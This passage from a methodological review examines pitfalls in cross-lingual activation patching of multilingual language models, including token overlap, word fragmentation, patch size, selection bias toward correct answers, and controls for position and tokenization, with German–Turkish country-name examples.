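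Answers can also be spelled the same in different languages. "Piano" is the same word in English and Catalan, so an edit that makes this token more likely can seem to transfer between them. "Paris" has the same spelling in English, French, German and Turkish. Rome is a better test answer for these languages because it is "Rome" in English and French, but "Rom" in German and "Roma" in Turkish.

Experiments differ a lot in how well they avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues kept people's names in English in all five of their languages, so the names overlapped completely. Zhou and colleagues used separate models with separate vocabularies, which rules out shared tokens as an explanation. With a single multilingual model, researchers can report results by degree of token overlap and base claims about shared concepts on names that have no tokens in common across languages. Even languages that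 don't use the Latin alphabet can share tokens, since Japanese and Chinese both write "capital" as 首都.

### Fragmented words in the first layers

When a word is tokenized differently in two languages, a model may need a different number of layers in each language to put the word together. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found signs of this in models they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of text in each language, and their main models had 12 layers.

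A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute for a model's MLP blocks, built from features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads the state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Harrasse and colleagues used these features to trace how the model arrived at a prediction. They also measured how multilingual each feature was:

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

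Here $p_l(f)$ is the share of the feature's activations that occur in language $l$, counted over text sequences. They rescaled the score to run from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to 1, for one equally active in all five.

The scores were highest in the middle layers across different mixtures of training data, including one without English. But where the tokenization was clean, the first attention and MLP blocks sometimes already linked words with the same meaning across languages. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the layers up to layer 3 reassembled.

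An early-layer patch from English to Arabic may therefore put a complete word where the Arabic run has only a fragment. Tokenization also partly explains the low scores in early layers. A feature that detects an Arabic fragment can be active only in Arabic text, even if the model later treats the completed word like its English counterpart.

The study doesn't show how much of the gap between Arabic and English comes from fragmentation, because Harrasse and colleagues used only one tokenizing method and didn't compare whole and fragmented versions of the same Arabic words. When they trained the model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, it got better at assembling tokens in the early layers, but the largest changes were in the late layers, so the weaker languages probably had problems there too.

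### Longer words make larger patches

A full-span patch overwrites every token of a word, so its size depends on the tokenizer. If it covers layers 8 to 31, it replaces 24 vectors for a one-token word and 96 for a four-token word. The share of the prompt it overwrites also changes. "France" is one of five tokens in "The capital of France is", while "Fransa'nın" would be four of five in "Fransa'nın başkenti" if "başkenti" were a single token. The Turkish patch is then much closer than the English one to overwriting the whole prompt, which would reproduce the donor run.

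Dividing the effect by the number of tokens doesn't correct for this, because the effects of individual tokens aren't additive. Busigin and Pinter replaced the states of the middle tokens in split words with states from splits that the model had failed to assemble. Corrupting all the middle tokens together did 1.6 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects in five-token words, and 1.4 times as much in four-token words. When only one token was corrupted, the others partly compensated for it.

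The number of layers patched at once also matters. For GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports only a weak peak in the middle layers, or none, when researchers patched a single MLP block at the last subject token. When they patched windows of several layers, corrupting the subject with random noise gave a much clearer peak than replacing it with another subject. The last subject token also stood out more when they measured probability than when they measured the difference between two logits. A comparison between languages therefore needs to keep the layer range, patch size and measure constant.

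Last-token and word-final patches avoid part of this problem because they overwrite one position in every language. However, that position can hold all of a short word or only a quarter of a longer one.

### Correct answers are a biased sample

Many studies keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, because a patch can't reveal how the model finds an answer it never finds. This also removes the cases where the languages are most likely to differ. In the reading test used by Ravisankar and colleagues, the counts for English and Italian work out as follows:

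| | Right in Italian | Wrong in Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 575 | 148 |
| Wrong in English | 49 | 128 |

A study of shared mechanisms would usually keep the 575 questions the model gets right in both languages. Ravisankar and colleagues kept the 148 because they wanted to explain Italian failures. They repaired 68.9% of those answers at layer 14, but this result covers about a sixth of the test and is weak evidence of how the model handles the 575.

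The bias can be largest in the language that the model knows least. In this invented example, the model handles 60 of 100 facts with a mechanism it shares with English and 40 with separate ones. The separate mechanisms fail more often, especially in the weaker language:

| | All facts | Answered correctly in a strong language | Answered correctly in a weak language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | 60 | 54 | 42 |
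| Separate mechanisms | 40 | 24 | 8 |
| Proportion shared | 60% | 69% | 84% |

A researcher who keeps only correct answers would conclude that the weak language shares more with English than the strong one does. This assumes that separate mechanisms fail more often, which is plausible if the model has seen little text in the weak language, but would need testing.

Tamayo and colleagues describe a filter of this kind. After editing facts in one language, they trained classifiers on single attention heads to tell true from false statements in the other language, counting the edited facts as true. The best heads reached about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. But they had first removed the facts that the edited model got wrong in the other language, which raised some of the top accuracies by about 8%. The remaining facts had already transferred, so the classifiers were more likely to find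 something in common.

It's safer to keep all the items, measure how far each patch shifts the model from "Paris" towards "Roma", and report the four groups in the English–Italian table separately. Studies that select verbs by how the tokenizer splits them, as Gidi and colleagues did, need the same check.

### What each patch would show

In the German donor prompt "Italien hat als Hauptstadt" ("Italy has as its capital"), the country name comes first, so its state can't already contain a request for a capital. The Turkish recipient prompt is "Fransa'nın başkenti". As before, the country name is split into "Ital" and "ien" in German, and "Fransa'nın" is split into "Fran", "sa", an apostrophe and "nın" in Turkish.

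The first of three hypotheses is that both languages keep the country in the same format at the last token of the name. The second is that the format is the same, but the Turkish run keeps the country at "sa", the end of the stem. The third is that the languages use separate mechanisms, and the Turkish run can't use a German state.

| Patch | Shared state at "nın" | Shared state at "sa" | Separate mechanisms | What the result separates |
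|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt, early layer | Paris | Paris | Paris | Nothing |
| Last token of the prompt, after the last layer | German "Rom" | German "Rom" | German "Rom" | Nothing |
| Word-final, "ien" to "nın" | Roma | Paris | No rise in Roma | Only a success separates "nın" from the other two |
| Mean-pooled, average of "Ital" and "ien" to all four tokens | Roma, perhaps weaker | Roma, perhaps weaker | No rise in Roma | A success separates shared from separate |
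| Full-span, "ien" to all four tokens | Roma | Roma | No rise in Roma | Shared from separate, if the controls work |
| "ien" to one Turkish token at a time | Roma only at "nın" | Roma only at "sa" | No rise in Roma anywhere | All three, if one token is enough |

The word patches in the table start in a middle layer and continue to the last. For each, the researcher should measure how much more likely "Roma" becomes, because a German state that the Turkish run can't use may still make "Paris" less likely by removing the information about France.

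A last-token patch at a layer between the two extremes may be more informative, since the later layers of the Turkish run have to use a German state that doesn't yet contain the answer. But it can't show which token of the name supplied the country. It may also change only the output language. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, the copied last-token state of every model contained, at some depth, the output language but not yet the answer. The German patch could then make the model name France's capital in German, which is "Paris", the same as in Turkish.

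A failed word-final patch is the most ambiguous result. The languages may share a state at "sa", they may use separate mechanisms, or the state at the end of the word may not contain the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues may have found the last of these for about a fifth of multi-token words.

Full-span patching can help here, but only with a suitable rule for filling the span. Repetition would put the state from "Ital", where the name is still incomplete, on "sa", so the patch could fail even if the languages share a format. Copying the state from "ien" to all four tokens avoids this. If that works but copying the state to any single token doesn't, the model may be using country information from several tokens at once, which none of the three hypotheses allows for.

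### Controls for position, size and direction

| Control | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Donor in the same language | Turkish "İtalya'nın" into "Fransa'nın" | Loss caused by the patch itself |
| Deliberately wrong position | "ien" into "başkenti" | Whether the choice of position matters |
| Unrelated word with the same number of tokens | A two-token German noun instead of "Italien" | Damage from overwriting that many states |
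| Opposite direction | A Turkish state into the German prompt | Effects of unequal length, endings and word order |
| Same word, different tokens | "Fransa'nın" with its boundaries moved | Effect of tokenization within one language |

The same-language donor sets a ceiling, and the unrelated word sets a floor. With $s$ for the success rate of each patch, the researcher can express the transfer between languages as

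$$T = \frac{s_{\text{cross}} - s_{\text{unrelated}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

For example, if the German donor succeeds in 60% of cases, the Turkish donor in 80% and the unrelated word in 10%, then $T$ is (60 − 10)/(80 − 10), or about 71%. The ratio becomes unreliable when the ceiling and the floor are close together.

Patching between Turkish prompts gives a fair ceiling only if it has the same token mismatch as patching from German. "İtalya'nın" and "Fransa'nın" probably have similar lengths and the same ending, so patching between them is easier than fitting "Italien" into four Turkish tokens. The researcher should also choose Turkish donors whose names have two tokens. Any remaining difference between the results for German and Turkish donors is then less likely to come from length.

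If patching in the activation from "ien" makes "Roma" more likely by the same amount at "başkenti" as at "nın", later tokens can get the country from either position, and the success at "nın" doesn't support the position map. The wrong position used for comparison has to be chosen for each layer, because the final token can be wrong in early layers and right in late ones, as in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*.

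Patching in a shuffled donor, which is another country's state, shows how much of the effect any country would produce. Patching in an unrelated noun such as "Gabel" ("fork"), if it has two tokens, shows what happens when the country is removed.

Patching in both directions helps because many token effects appear in only one direction. A German state may fail when patched into a Turkish prompt because three of the original tokens remain, while a Turkish state may fail in a German prompt because "nın" mostly encodes an ending. A difference between the directions is therefore poor evidence of separate mechanisms. Results above the floor in both directions are better evidence of a shared format, provided the names share no tokens.

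### The same word with different tokens

The most direct way to test the effect of tokenization is to change it while keeping the text and the language the same. A tokenizer always splits a given text in one way, called the canonical tokenization, but its vocabulary usually allows others. A researcher can feed the model "France" as the two tokens "Fr" and "ance" and repeat the patch. If patches into the split English name fail as often as patches into the Turkish name, tokenization is enough to explain the Turkish failures.

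Models often still perform well when English text is split into different tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly split the prompts of 20 benchmarks into smaller tokens. Among instruction-tuned models, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its performance, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B 73.1%. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, seemed to interpret the prompts correctly, but they processed the odd tokens as misspellings and produced similar ones, as in "glade tio hear". GPT-2 XL and the Goldfish models are base models, so splitting their prompts this way as a control could damage their output even if the concept is preserved.

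*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages on six tasks. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its performance, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4%, and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Performance fell more in languages whose words are normally split into more tokens. The losses largely remained when the new tokenization was almost the same length as the canonical one. Matching the number of tokens between languages therefore doesn't remove the effect of tokenization, because the positions of the token boundaries also matter.

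They also compared languages more directly by taking the last token's final-layer state for each sentence and searching for the sentence in another language with the most similar state. Changing the tokens but not the sentences made this search find the correct translation less often in all three models. Tokenization alone can therefore lower the measured similarity between two languages.

Ordinary Turkish tokens may be less harmful than artificially cut English ones, because the model has seen the Turkish tokens in training and has rarely, if ever, seen "Fr" and "ance" used for "France". An English control may therefore exaggerate the effect of tokenization, but it may also understate it, because English is relatively robust to such cuts. Changing the tokens in both languages is more informative than changing them only in English, but some languages can hardly be split further. Qwen3, for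 example, already cuts Bengali, Tamil and Telugu almost into single characters.

Selection affects this control too. Ghosh and Jyothi modelled the odds of a correct answer to English science questions after the change of tokens. The odds were about 31 times as high if the model had answered correctly with the canonical tokens, and each additional token per word cut them to about a third. A study that keeps only correct answers therefore keeps the items least sensitive to tokenization.

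Additional training does not easily remove a model's sensitivity to tokenization. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3 8B on English questions tokenized in many different ways. With their best mixture, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on random tokenizations and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical ones, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%. Training also changes the model that the researcher wanted to study.

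The researcher should check that the model can reconstruct the word from the chosen split before using that split in a patch. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 7B reconstructed "folder" from "fo" and "lder" but largely failed to reconstruct "food" from "fo" and "od". They ranked splits by how closely the late-layer state at the last token resembled that of the whole word. The model's most likely next token was the same as after the whole word for 78% of splits in the top fifth and 24% in the bottom fifth. A simple classifier could predict from the state at layer 2 which splits would succeed. Given a successful split from the top fifth and a failed one from the bottom fifth, it scored the successful one higher 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words in ordinary sentences.

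Even good splits may be easier for a model to process than real multi-token words. Kaplan and colleagues split words that normally have their own token, and in 93.2% of cases the state at the last piece was closest to the original word in at least one layer. Rare names have no token of their own, so the same test can't be run on them.

### Changing only the position rule

Varying the position rule while keeping the model, task, languages and layers the same directly measures how much the rule matters. Ravisankar and colleagues did this for the last two tokens of the prompt, a colon and a space, and got different curves. Both tokens belong to the shared template, though, so the comparison doesn't help with choosing a token inside a word.

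Dumas and colleagues patched first at the end of the prompt and then at the end of a noun, using the same model and translation task. But they also switched from patching one layer to patching all later layers, so the change in output can't be attributed to position alone. The same is true of Zhou and colleagues' switch from patching at the last token to patching at the country. Qian and Scherrer patched at the source sentence as well as the last token, but the sentence was the same in both prompts.

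None of these experiments compares word-final, mean-pooled and full-span patching between languages under otherwise equal conditions, so the predictions in the table above are inferences from how the patches work. How much the results would differ between the rules is unknown. If one study finds transfer with a word-final patch and another finds none with a last-token patch, the two results may be compatible even for the same model.
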